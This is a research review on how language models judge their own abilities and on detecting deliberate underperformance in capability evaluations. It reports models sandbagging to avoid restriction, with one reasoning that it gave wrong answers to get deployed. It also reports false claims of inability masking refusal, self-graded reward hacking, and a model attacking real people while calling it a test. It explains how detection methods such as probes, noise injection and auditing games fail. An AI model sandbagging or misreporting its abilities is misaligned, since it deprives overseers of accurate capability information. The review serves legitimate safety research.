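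A more informative experiment would train a probe on neutral prompts with varied wording to predict whether the model will answer correctly, then apply it in several roles. Suppose a model solves 80% of problems with no role, but when asked to answer as a layperson, it solves 50% and says it can solve 30%. If the probe still predicts about 80%, the model's estimate of its underlying ability probably hasn't changed with the role. If the probe predicts 50%, it may be tracking the model's score in the role. A prediction near 30% would suggest that the model's internal estimate matches what it says. These results would mean little unless the probe first predicted correct answers well without a role.

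## Can training change a model's view of its own competence across roles?

A self-description that comes from training persists after the prompt is deleted. Training on a few hundred short reactions can make some models withhold answers they are able to give, and part of the change in their self-descriptions persists outside the role they were trained in. This evidence comes mainly from one experiment, and it is less certain that the training changed a belief about competence in particular.

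### Six beliefs and 343 reactions

Wu and colleagues based their prediction on Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy. In Beck's model, a person's core beliefs about themselves shape their immediate thoughts, how they cope, what they notice and how they explain events. If something similar is true of language models, training on immediate thoughts alone should change the rest too.

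The researchers used three pairs of opposite beliefs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. They adapted 173 everyday situations from clinical cases and combined them with questions such as "What went through your mind?" GPT-4o then wrote a brief first-person reaction from each belief, plus a neutral one. This produced 343 reactions per belief (342 for "lovable"). Words that name a belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions written from it, so the models could not learn the belief just by repeating phrases such as "I am incapable". During training, every model had the same role, an ordinary person talking with a counsellor.

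The team took ten open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, and trained a separate small add-on to each model for each belief. They then gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians, with 96 situations and six possible replies to each, one per belief. Nine clinically trained raters who hadn't seen the key matched 79.5% of the replies to the intended belief, compared with 16.7% expected from guessing.

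In this test, the researchers scored each reply by its average log-probability per token, given the situation and the question. They took the highest-scoring reply as the model's choice, so the model wrote nothing itself. Averaging keeps replies from scoring lower just because they are longer.

The main analysis used 60 questions about things the training had not targeted, such as coping, memory and the causes of events. The share of choices on these questions that matched the trained belief rose from 16.7% to between 31% and 41%, depending on the model.

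Any further training might change a model's self-description, so the researchers also trained versions of three models on the neutral reactions. In every run, the version trained on a belief chose that belief more often than the neutral version did. This control was needed because neutral training alone raised choices of "worthy" by 14 to 24 points. Training on a belief also did more than make replies generally more positive or negative. When a model chose a reply of the same kind as its trained belief, positive or negative, it picked the trained belief about half the time. Choosing evenly among the three replies of that kind would have given a third.

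### Answers a model had but did not give

To test behaviour, Wu and colleagues used 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and added the option "I don't know". They measured the average probability each model gave this option, and also scored its answers without that option. The table compares the "incapable" and "capable" versions of three models, including three training runs of Llama.

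| Model | Rise in "I don't know", in points | Correct without the option: incapable | Correct without the option: capable | Ratio of "I don't know" where both were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 1 | 6.8 | 54.5% | 52.3% | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 2 | 7.1 | 52.0% | 53.0% | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 3 | 8.7 | 53.9% | 53.2% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8 | 62.7% | 60.6% | 5.6 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 11.9 | 63.4% | 65.2% | 4.0 |

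The table shows no consistent drop in how many questions the "incapable" versions got right when they had to choose an answer. A drop would be expected if the training had erased knowledge. But similar totals could hide a change in which questions each version could answer, so the researchers also looked only at questions that both versions had answered correctly. In the first Llama run there were 389 of these, and the average probability of "I don't know" on them was 9.8% for the "incapable" version and 3.1% for the "capable" version. If answers were sampled from these probabilities, the "incapable" version would abstain on about 38 questions it could get right, and the "capable" version on about 12.

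The training therefore made the models withhold correct answers, in the sense that the models gave these answers less often although they were still available. The models may not have been sure of them, though. A model can pick the right option by a narrow margin or by luck, and the training may have narrowed the margin without changing which option came first. The researchers also added this comparison after their main analysis. Because it compares two versions trained in opposite directions, it can't show how much of the gap comes from "incapable" training raising abstention and how much from "capable" training lowering it.

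The training data contained little that could have directly taught the models to abstain. The phrase "I don't know" appeared in 4 of the 343 "incapable" reactions and in 5 of the "worthless" ones, yet the "worthless" training had a smaller effect on abstention in every set. The "incapable" versions were also 9 to 14 points more likely than the "capable" ones to stop after being told that their answer to a math problem was wrong.

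Other forms of character training also seem to leave ability largely intact. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three open models on 11 personas, some humorous and some malevolent, and found little or no change in scores on common capability tests.

### Outside the training role

Wu and colleagues repeated the questionnaire with no system prompt and with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." In these two settings, the shift towards the trained belief was 44% to 88% as large as in the counselling role, so a 20-point shift in that role would correspond to one of about 9 to 18 points. All ten models also still chose the trained belief more often than expected by chance, based on the other beliefs of the same kind.

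This is good evidence that the change is not confined to one role. But the 44% to 88% range describes choices on the questionnaire, not how often the models said "I don't know", and neither new setting contradicted the trained belief. A harder test would give the "incapable" version the role of a confident expert and measure its abstention and accuracy. If it sounded confident but still abstained on questions it could answer, the role would have changed its manner but not its trained habit of abstaining. The researchers did not test whether long conversations or contradictory evidence would weaken the belief.

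### The same beliefs in a prompt

The team also supplied the beliefs through prompts, using a single sentence, a description of 58 to 84 words, or the description with up to 32 sample reactions. The most effective prompt for each model moved its questionnaire choices by 6.7 to 21.4 points, compared with 14.4 to 23.9 for training. The researchers picked the best of five prompts after seeing the results, which biases the comparison in favour of prompting.

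On behaviour, neither method was consistently stronger. The table shows the difference between the "incapable" and "capable" conditions, in points.

| Model | "I don't know": training | "I don't know": one sentence | "I don't know": description | Giving up on hard problems: training | Giving up on hard problems: one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 13.0 | 33.5 |
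| Qwen3-8B | 15.8 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 20.9 | 32.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 11.9 | 7.0 | 13.4 | 10.0 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.8 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 10.5 | 21.2 |

Across four tasks and four models, prompts reproduced the effect of training in 14 of 16 cases. Both exceptions were in Qwen3-8B, where only training clearly made the model abstain more often and stop more often after a correction. But it gave up on hard problems more often with a one-sentence prompt than after training. A prompt that states the belief openly may work partly as an instruction to act on it, and giving up is an obvious way to do that.

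Another result suggests that the two methods work differently. When the researchers controlled for how similar each questionnaire reply was in meaning to the training reactions, the specific effect of the trained belief remained, but that of the prompted description almost vanished. The prompted models may have been choosing replies that resembled the description they had just read.

The 6.8 to 15.8 point range does not hold for Qwen3.5-9B. Its trained versions differed in abstention by only 4.8 points, a smaller difference than with two of the prompts.

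### A view of competence or a negative outlook?

Stated confidence, the measure most studies of roles use, seems to be lower with negative self-beliefs in general, not just those about competence. On a scale from 1 to 9, the "incapable" version of Llama in the first run gave confidence ratings 2.33 points lower than the "capable" version. The "worthless" version's ratings were 2.44 points lower than the "worthy" version's, and the "unlovable" version's were 1.36 points lower than the "lovable" version's. Wu and colleagues had predicted that the competence pair would show the largest difference, but it did so in only one of the five sets.

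The effect on abstention was more specific to competence. In Qwen3-8B, the competence pair changed abstention by 15.8 points, while the other two pairs each changed it by less than one. The contrast was weaker in Gemma-4-E4B, where the competence pair changed abstention by 11.9 points and the other two changed it by 7.4 and 6.2.

The training also lowered the models' opinion of other people's abilities. When the researchers rewrote the questionnaire to ask about people called Sam and Jordan, the models' judgements of them shifted by nearly as much as their judgements of themselves, even though Jordan had never appeared in the training data. Presenting the reactions as Sam's thoughts still changed the model's answers about itself, by 16.5 points in Llama, compared with 22.0 when they were presented as the model's own replies.

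Another check raises the most serious doubt. The researchers measured how likely each reply was after the prompt "Say something" and subtracted that from its questionnaire score. The shift in Llama fell from about 23 points to 6.1, and it was no longer larger for the trained belief than for others of its kind. Most of the questionnaire effect therefore came from the model becoming more likely to produce sentences that express the belief in any situation. Having a belief could amount to this in a language model, but we would expect the same result from a model that had learned a way of talking. The abstention results are better evidence of a wider change because the questions were unrelated to the training situations.

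Accuracy fell on some tasks. On 200 factual questions from a second test, the "incapable" version of Qwen3-8B got eight fewer right than the "capable" one, a 4-point gap that could be due to chance. On questions about social situations, all three negative beliefs lowered accuracy in every set, and the "incapable" versions scored 4 to 11 points below the "capable" ones. A negative outlook may make the wrong reading of a social situation seem more plausible, so "withheld but not lost" fairly describes only the factual results.

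All the training reactions were synthetic and in English, and each set expressed a single belief, whereas real training data would mix many beliefs. Replacing some of the reactions with ones that expressed other negative beliefs made the effect less specific to the target belief.

### Training models to predict their own success

Other studies have trained models directly to assess their own abilities, and this training can damage the abilities being assessed. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026; not the *StudentSim* team) had six Qwen3 and OLMo2 models decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system. They labelled each problem based on five attempts by the original model, trained the model on those labels, and then measured its solving ability again.

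Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for a correct decision, left average performance nearly unchanged, at 100.8% of the original in mathematics and 102.0% in science. The quality of Qwen3-4B's decisions in mathematics rose from 0.51 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect. Fine-tuning on the labels alone left the models with only 33.7% of their original performance in mathematics and 19.9% in science. OLMo2-7B kept just 2.1% in mathematics and 0.6% in science. A drop this large suggests the model may have stopped writing out solutions, in which case more training might restore the ability.

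Fine-tuning on examples doesn't have to damage a model's abilities. When Yang and colleagues mixed ordinary problems into the training, Qwen3-4B kept all of its ability in mathematics. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) also avoided the damage when they trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B to state confidence figures based on how consistently the model answered each question. The examples included the model's own most common answer, so the training covered answering questions as well as stating confidence. On new questions of the kinds used in training, GPT-4.1-mini's expected calibration error fell by 0.57 and its AUROC rose by 0.17, while its accuracy changed by one point, which was not statistically significant.

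These gains did not spread as widely as Wu's trained beliefs. Training a model to put a number on its confidence did not reliably make it better at choosing which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, and training it to choose did not reliably improve its numerical confidence. If the training had improved a single underlying view of the model's ability, both skills should have improved. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) likewise reports that training models to predict their own behaviour did not consistently improve their performance on questions about capability. That training also changed the behaviour the models were predicting, so their predictions have to be compared with what they do after training.

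Some of what models learn is nevertheless about themselves. Yang and colleagues compared each model's decisions on 722 programming problems with its own success rate and with that of an unrelated model, OLMoE. The decisions had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with the model's own success rate when OLMoE's was held constant, and 0.04 to 0.09 with OLMoE's when the model's own was held constant. The decisions therefore reflected more than which problems are hard for any model.

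Depending on what it rewards, training can also raise a model's claimed ability while lowering its performance. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B graded their own work. When the grade served as the reward, Llama's grades for its summaries rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while its measured accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under an outside reward.

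### The trained confidence of the Assistant

The most widely used trained role is the default Assistant, and its training also changes claimed ability more than performance. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Stated confidence rose in every comparison. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Test | Confidence: base | Confidence: tuned | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: tuned | ECE: base | ECE: tuned |
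|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 49.2% | 90.4% | 82.2% | 82.2% | 0.330 | 0.085 |
| MMLU | 48.2% | 91.8% | 64.1% | 68.4% | 0.166 | 0.237 |
| Common sense | 46.8% | 91.1% | 70.8% | 75.9% | 0.240 | 0.159 |

The base model's average confidence was just under 50% on all three tests, and the tuned model's was just over 90%, although their accuracy varied widely between tests. Tuning improved calibration on two tests, because the base model had been very underconfident on them, and worsened it on MMLU. Confidence above 90% suits easy questions better, but neither model adjusted its average confidence to the difficulty of the test.

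Sanz-Guerrero and two co-authors separated the effect of this training from that of the chat format, which marks the model's text as the assistant's turn. They tested six pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU and measured confidence by answer probabilities. Tuning alone raised expected calibration error by an average of 13.1 points, and adding the chat format raised it by another 2.7. Most of the miscalibration therefore remains when an evaluator removes the chat format.

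## Can evaluators tell a role effect from deliberate underperformance?

Evaluators can often show that a model could have scored higher, but they usually can't tell why it didn't. A role assigned in a prompt, a trained habit of giving up and a deliberate attempt to hide an ability can all produce the same low score. The cause matters most in tests of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, because developers and governments use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs.

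### Four explanations of a low score

Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions right on a test of hazardous biology. It may be unable to answer the rest. It may be playing a low-skill role, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did when it posed as a weak mathematics student. It may be unwilling to help with the subject but claim that it can't. Or it may be underperforming strategically to avoid the consequences of a higher score, such as restrictions on its use.

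Changing one thing at a time can help to separate these explanations. In the simplest cases, the score should respond as follows:

| Explanation | Remove the role | Ask equally hard questions on a harmless subject | Hide all signs of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Stays low | Stays low | Stays low |
| Obedience to a low-skill role | Rises | Stays low | Stays low |
| Refusal expressed as inability | Stays low | Rises | Stays low |
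| Strategic underperformance | Stays low | Rises if the model hides only dangerous abilities | Rises |

Real cases are harder because several explanations can apply at once, and evaluators may not find harmless questions of the same difficulty or a convincing way to hide a test. A model can also be sincerely wrong about itself, as Gemini may have been when its prompt identified it as Qwen.

### When "can't" depends on the subject

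In February 2025, Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* described a model whose claims about its own ability changed with the subject of the request. The researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet whether it was "physically" able to draw various things in ASCII art (pictures made of text characters). They set morality aside and told the model it didn't have to draw anything. Claude said it could draw a cat, a mango and a person skiing, but not a bomb, death or tear gas.

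The denials were false as worded. When asked to draw a bomb, Claude said that it couldn't make pictures out of text characters at all, although it had drawn a cat when asked in the same way. It was the default Assistant throughout, so a model's claimed ability can change without any change of role.

The researchers selected these examples. They tried pairs of one pleasant and one unpleasant subject, and only about three quarters of the pairs produced a "can" and a "can't". However, they found no pair in which Claude claimed it could draw only the unpleasant subject. This is better evidence than the examples, although the post doesn't give the number of pairs. The researchers also suspect that the word "physically" made Claude unsure of its abilities, so the subject influenced its answer. Claude certainly contradicted itself in its reply about drawing two friends, saying that it could make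 ASCII art and then that it couldn't create images in any way. The later Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not show the pattern.

Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar when the researchers asked it to search GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It listed projects about "delicious fish" and robins singing, but said it couldn't search for "rotten fish" or robins fighting. Here the model had no internet access, so the denials were accurate and the lists were misleading. Only the inconsistency suggests unwillingness, so an evaluator who saw just the reply about rotten fish would have had no reason to doubt it.

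In a third case, a tester asked an early version of a newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could operate a computer, to find photos of the tester on the web. The model said it couldn't access the internet, though other copies had been browsing Wikipedia. When the tester asked what would happen if it clicked on Firefox, the model clicked on the text editor next to Firefox instead, which could have been an accident.

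Anthropic makes no strong claim about how often this happens or why. Training a model to turn down unpleasant requests may also teach it phrases that deny ability, in which case the model would not be planning to mislead anyone.

### Instructions, incentives and motives

Much of the research on sandbagging, or strategic underperformance, starts with an instruction to do badly. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed that prompting or fine-tuning could make models do badly on chosen tests while keeping their general performance. In one prompt, they told a model to answer wrongly if a correct answer might provide dangerous information, and it gave wrong answers to questions it answered correctly under ordinary instructions.

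In *Lessons from a Chimp* (July 2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) argue that this result does not reveal a motive, because we would also expect it if models simply tend to follow instructions. The sandbagging experiment shows that a model can underperform when told to, but not that it tends to do so otherwise. They compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, which in their view relied on anecdotes and lacked proper controls.

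This objection is weaker if the developer is the one with a motive. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) counts underperformance as strategic whether the developer or the model initiates it. A company that wanted a lenient assessment could secretly instruct its model to do badly, and the model would only have to obey. The result should therefore worry a regulator who doesn't trust the developer, even though it isn't evidence of the model's own aims.

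Other experiments give the model an incentive to do badly instead of an instruction. In one that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and information that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the questions right. The model scored lower than it did without this information, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

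An incentive in a prompt can still be a hint about what the researchers want. The prompt also gives the model the role of an AI system with a goal and a reason to protect it. Summerfield and colleagues compare such a model to an actor playing a gangster, since the crimes on stage reveal little about the actor's own wishes. On this view, the low score would itself be a role effect.

*Propensities Please* (2026) uses a fictional test with the same difficulty. The model sees only the task in one condition. In the other, it first reads that it has answered ten questions correctly, that models with more than ten correct answers will have some of their capabilities removed, and that it needs a low score to stay in use. If its score falls only in the second condition, inability can't explain the drop. But the added text is close to an instruction to score low.

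By December 2025, AISI had found that models could sandbag when prompted but had no evidence of models trying to do so spontaneously, according to a summary of its trends report by the law firm CMS (*Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?*, 2026). Whether underperformance in the incentive experiments counts as "spontaneous" depends on how strongly the incentive hints at it.

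### What selective underperformance requires

A model can get a question wrong on purpose as long as it has some idea of the right answer. Underperforming selectively to reach a particular score takes more self-knowledge, because the model has to estimate how many questions it would otherwise get right, and which ones.

Suppose a model thinks it can answer 90 of 100 questions correctly and wants to score 50. It picks 40 of the 90 at random and answers them wrongly. If it could actually have answered only 70 correctly, all of them among those 90, it will score about 39. Most models overestimate how often they will succeed, so this plan would tend to produce scores below the target. The shortfall depends on the estimate the model acts on, which may differ from the one it states in a role.

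A model trained to underperform may need no self-knowledge to do so. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, trained models to do badly under certain conditions and suggest that the models may have learned only a reflex, without understanding that they were underperforming. A model without such a reflex might have to reason about whether, where and how to do badly. Evaluators could detect the underperformance if that reasoning appears in text they can read.

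### Scoring worse than chance

A model that deliberately avoids right answers may score worse than one that guesses. Clinical psychologists use the same idea to detect people who fake symptoms. On a test of 100 questions with four options each, a guesser gets 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 4.33.$$

A score of 12 is 13 points, or three standard deviations, below the average for guessing. A guesser would score 12 or lower only about once in 1,000 tests, so whoever scored 12 probably used some knowledge of the right answers to avoid them.

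Checking for below-chance scores misses most underperformance. A model that could get 90 questions right but deliberately gets only 40 still scores well above chance. A below-chance score also doesn't establish a motive, because a model told to play a contrarian might score that low too. It may not even show that the model knows the right answers, since a sincere but misinformed model can do worse than guessing on questions written around popular misconceptions.

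*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) looked for this pattern in three small models from 2024: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. The models answered 500 MMLU-Pro questions in each of four subjects. Each question had ten options, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. One prompt told the models that they were being evaluated and should deliberately underperform, as if they were much weaker. Other prompts, each used for about a third of the questions, told them to answer as a struggling undergraduate or to pick the answer they thought least likely to be correct. The table shows average accuracy over the four subjects.

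| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to underperform | Struggling student | Told to pick the least likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45% | 43% | 44% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 40% | 26% | 39% | 21% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 42% | 39% | 44% | 5% |

No model scored below chance in any subject when told to underperform. The lowest score was 15.6%, for Llama in law. Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction and gave the same answer as before to 61% to 89% of questions, depending on the subject. The last column shows that they could avoid right answers, but telling them to underperform didn't make them do it. The student role had little effect on any model.

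Llama followed the instruction to do badly by favouring certain letters, whatever the options contained. It chose E for 31.8% of the questions and F for 26.1%. As a result, its accuracy on physics questions where E was correct rose by 32.7 points.

Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, then moved the options to different letters to check whether Llama was responding to their content. Llama chose E for 51.2% of the questions in the original order and 49.9% in the new one. With the options moved, it was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. The main planned test was inconclusive, however, because it required Llama to pick the same letter both times for more than 50% of individual questions, and Llama did so for only 37.3%.

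An evaluator could look for this kind of preference without access to the model's weights. But it appeared in only one of the three models, and nobody knows how often other stressful or confusing prompts would cause it. Cacioli also warns that more capable models may underperform by choosing wrong answers for their content, which would leave no such pattern. The below-chance test might work in that case, so its failure here doesn't show how well it would work on the models of late 2026.

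### Adding noise to a model's weights

Tice and colleagues looked for hidden ability by adding a small random number to each of the model's weights, testing the model, and repeating this with increasing amounts of noise. Noise normally lowers a model's score. But if the model is underperforming, the noise may disrupt whatever is holding its score down before it destroys the underlying ability, in which case the score will rise for a while.

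They tried 100 noise levels for each of five random patterns and calculated an improvement ratio:

$$\phi = \frac{m}{b}$$

Here $b$ is the score without noise and $m$ is the best score with it. A ratio of 1.5 means that the best noisy version scored 50% higher than the original. Choosing the best of so many results inflates the ratio, but the researchers treated models that weren't underperforming in the same way. These are some of their results:

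| Model | Test | Cause of underperformance | Ratio when performing normally | Ratio when underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Hazardous knowledge | Instruction | 1.074 | 1.178 |
| Mistral-7B | Hazardous knowledge | Instruction | 1.045 | 2.481 |
| Phi-3-medium | School science | Instruction | 1.028 | 10.286 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | School mathematics | Training | 1.000 | 5.000 |
| Mistral Large | School mathematics | Incentive | 1.075 | 1.515 |

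The ratio was significantly higher in all 17 combinations of model and test that used an instruction. A simple classifier using only this ratio identified underperformance with about 96% accuracy in models left out of its training. However, the ratios for normal performance and underperformance were sometimes close. Llama-3-8B's ratio was 1.143 on school mathematics when it was performing normally and 1.178 on hazardous knowledge when it was underperforming.

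A high ratio doesn't always mean that noise recovered an ability. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.286 could represent a rise from 7% to 72%, or from 2.4% to 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions. The prompt told the models to get most questions wrong, so noise that only made their answers random would also have raised their scores. Guessing can't explain the gains in school mathematics, where the questions aren't multiple choice.

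The Mistral Large result is the most relevant to motive. The system prompt encouraged the model to do as well as possible, but a developer's note said it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. The researchers made sure the model read the note. In a control version, the note said the model would not be deployed if it did badly. With the first note, the model got 66.6% of 30 problems right, and its reasoning described giving wrong answers so that it would be deployed. Two noisy versions of the model got all 30 right, and their reasoning didn't mention the incentive.

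Both versions asked for the model's best work, so the model probably did not score low because it was obeying an explicit instruction to underperform. But the note may still have acted as a hint, and the result comes from one model and 30 problems.

Noise may have raised the score by making the model attend less to the note. If so, noise might also undo the effect of a novice role, which depends on the prompt in the same way. Tice and colleagues didn't test ordinary roles, but one of their sandbagging prompts told the model to perform like a much less intelligent one, which is close to assigning a low-skill role. A rise in score under noise can therefore show that a model performed below its ability, but not whether it was hiding that ability or playing a role.

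### An auditing game

In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI published a harder test of detection methods. A red team prepared five models. It trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to underperform unless their input contained a password, which let it confirm that the ability was still there. The other three performed as well as they could, but two had distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A blue team had to work out which models were underperforming without knowing how the red team had trained them.

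The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and apply probes. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models. The table shows how likely the team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Underperforming? | Estimate without training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
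| Oak | Yes, on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. The estimates are probably exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagging model and at most 50% for an honest one.

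Yew was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team had the original as a trusted model for comparison, but Yew looked like a larger model, so the team expected more of it and treated ordinary mistakes as suspicious. An evaluator who overestimates what a model can do can likewise mistake ordinary errors for sandbagging.

Reading Cedar's answers did not reveal that it was underperforming, because the red team had trained it to imitate a real weaker model. In a practice game, the blue team had caught a model that learned from instructions to underperform, because it sometimes made clearly intentional errors.

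Prompting was also unreliable. The blue team tried worked examples and 16 system prompts to see whether any produced a surprising improvement. Many of these prompts raised the scores of honest models as much as those of sandbagging ones, and even apparently irrelevant text could raise scores. Cedar improved less than Yew. An expert role or another prompt change can raise a score for many reasons, so a gain is weak evidence that a model was hiding an ability.

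Probes did better, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. The team trained the probes on activations recorded while each model pretended to be an honest or a dishonest character. The probes gave high deception scores for Cedar on many tasks, but double negatives also raised the scores. On tic-tac-toe, the probes tended to indicate more deception when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered. They didn't work at all for Oak. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) likewise describes probe results as varying between models and generalising poorly across kinds of deception.

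After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried adding noise. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where it was performing well. They had typically seen a ratio of about 2 in models prompted to sandbag, so noise worked much less well on Cedar and Oak. But noise can work on models that learned to underperform in training. Tice and colleagues found ratios of 3.12 and 5 for two such models.

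### Training a model to show what it can do

Training on a single correct example was the most effective method in the game. The blue team fine-tuned a model on one answer from a stronger model, then tested it on the rest of the task. Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with its password. The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on its weak task, which involved finding hidden text on a computer system. The researchers did this afterwards, and Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

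One example rarely teaches a new skill, so a large gain suggests that the model already had most of the ability. But honest models also improved, including Baobab, which gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, so the blue team kept wrongly suspecting it. Most models became almost perfect at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always made the same moves and a model could copy the winning game. Oak was sandbagging, but its gain was larger than the sandbagging could explain, since its password raised its score by only 13 points.

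Training on a different task helped only when a model underperformed broadly. Training on an example from GPQA Diamond raised Cedar's score by 17 points on the computer task and by 41 on tic-tac-toe. Oak, which underperformed on just one task, hardly improved unless it was trained on that task. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't restore either model's performance, and it lowered most scores.

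Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and they recommend that developers train models on examples from the evaluation itself. If a model's performance then improves, evaluators who only want to know what it can do don't need to know whether the extra performance had been hidden or just not elicited, but those who want to know whether the model can be trusted do.

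Cedar and Oak may also have been easier to correct than a real sandbagging model, because they had learned a fixed habit. A model with its own reasons to underperform might perform well during training and underperform again elsewhere. Both models came from the same original model, and a single blue team examined only ten models across the two games, so the results can't establish a general detection rate.

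### Models that suspect a test

A model has to recognise tests to underperform only on them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that models can often recognise tests, and that larger models do it better. Comparing a model's behaviour with and without signs of a test is therefore difficult, because evaluators may be unable to create a version that the model doesn't recognise as a test.

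A model's suspicion that it is being tested isn't enough to show sandbagging. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure that comes closer, based on the internal activations of Anthropic's models. A judge model looks for cases where a model treats the situation as a test and lets this affect an important choice. It found this in 43% of behavioural audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But as cheema complains, Anthropic's published results give little or no indication of how the choices changed. The model could have behaved better, worse or more cautiously. The audits also examine conduct rather than scores on capability tests.

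Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to make it voice less suspicion. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. The same paper notes that counting stated suspicions gives only a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test, because it may do so without mentioning it.

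Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A model can also be wrong about being in a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task it was being tested on. In simulations of the incident, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. When a model says "this is only a test", that may therefore not be the real reason for its behaviour, including when it says this to explain a low score.

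## How far can capability evaluations rely on what a model says about itself?

A model's forecast of its own success can help an evaluator decide what to test, but a low forecast is a poor reason to skip a test, because the forecast can fall when the model's role changes even if its score stays the same. Other models' scores are also much better than the model's own forecast at predicting which subjects will be hard for it. In their 2026 reports, Anthropic and the independent evaluator METR based their conclusions about capability mainly on evidence other than models' self-assessments.

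### The evidence in 2026 reports

In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not use them to set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Later that month, METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks.

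In November, METR judged Mythos 5.2 to be substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results. It based this mainly on one task, a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on another questionnaire and interview. Anthropic answered the questionnaires in these assessments, so the answers give the developer's view of its model rather than the model's view of itself.

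Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains why the company decided that the model did not cross its threshold for automated AI research. The main reason was that staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them. Anthropic also considered a combined index of benchmark scores and internal measures of how fast its research was going. It did not list the model's opinion of its own ability among its reasons.

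Staff surveys are separate evidence, but they can be biased too. In an earlier survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, while the company estimated that it sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two. METR told Anthropic that it suspected the staff estimates were too high.

There are four ways an evaluator might use a model's own account of its abilities:

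| Use | What exists |
|---|---|
| Choosing which tests to run | An idea, absent from the evidence that METR and Anthropic list |
| Predicting success | Research experiments, such as those by Barkan and colleagues |
| Explaining failures | Research trials |
| Deciding when to stop or ask for help | Tests that score the decision |

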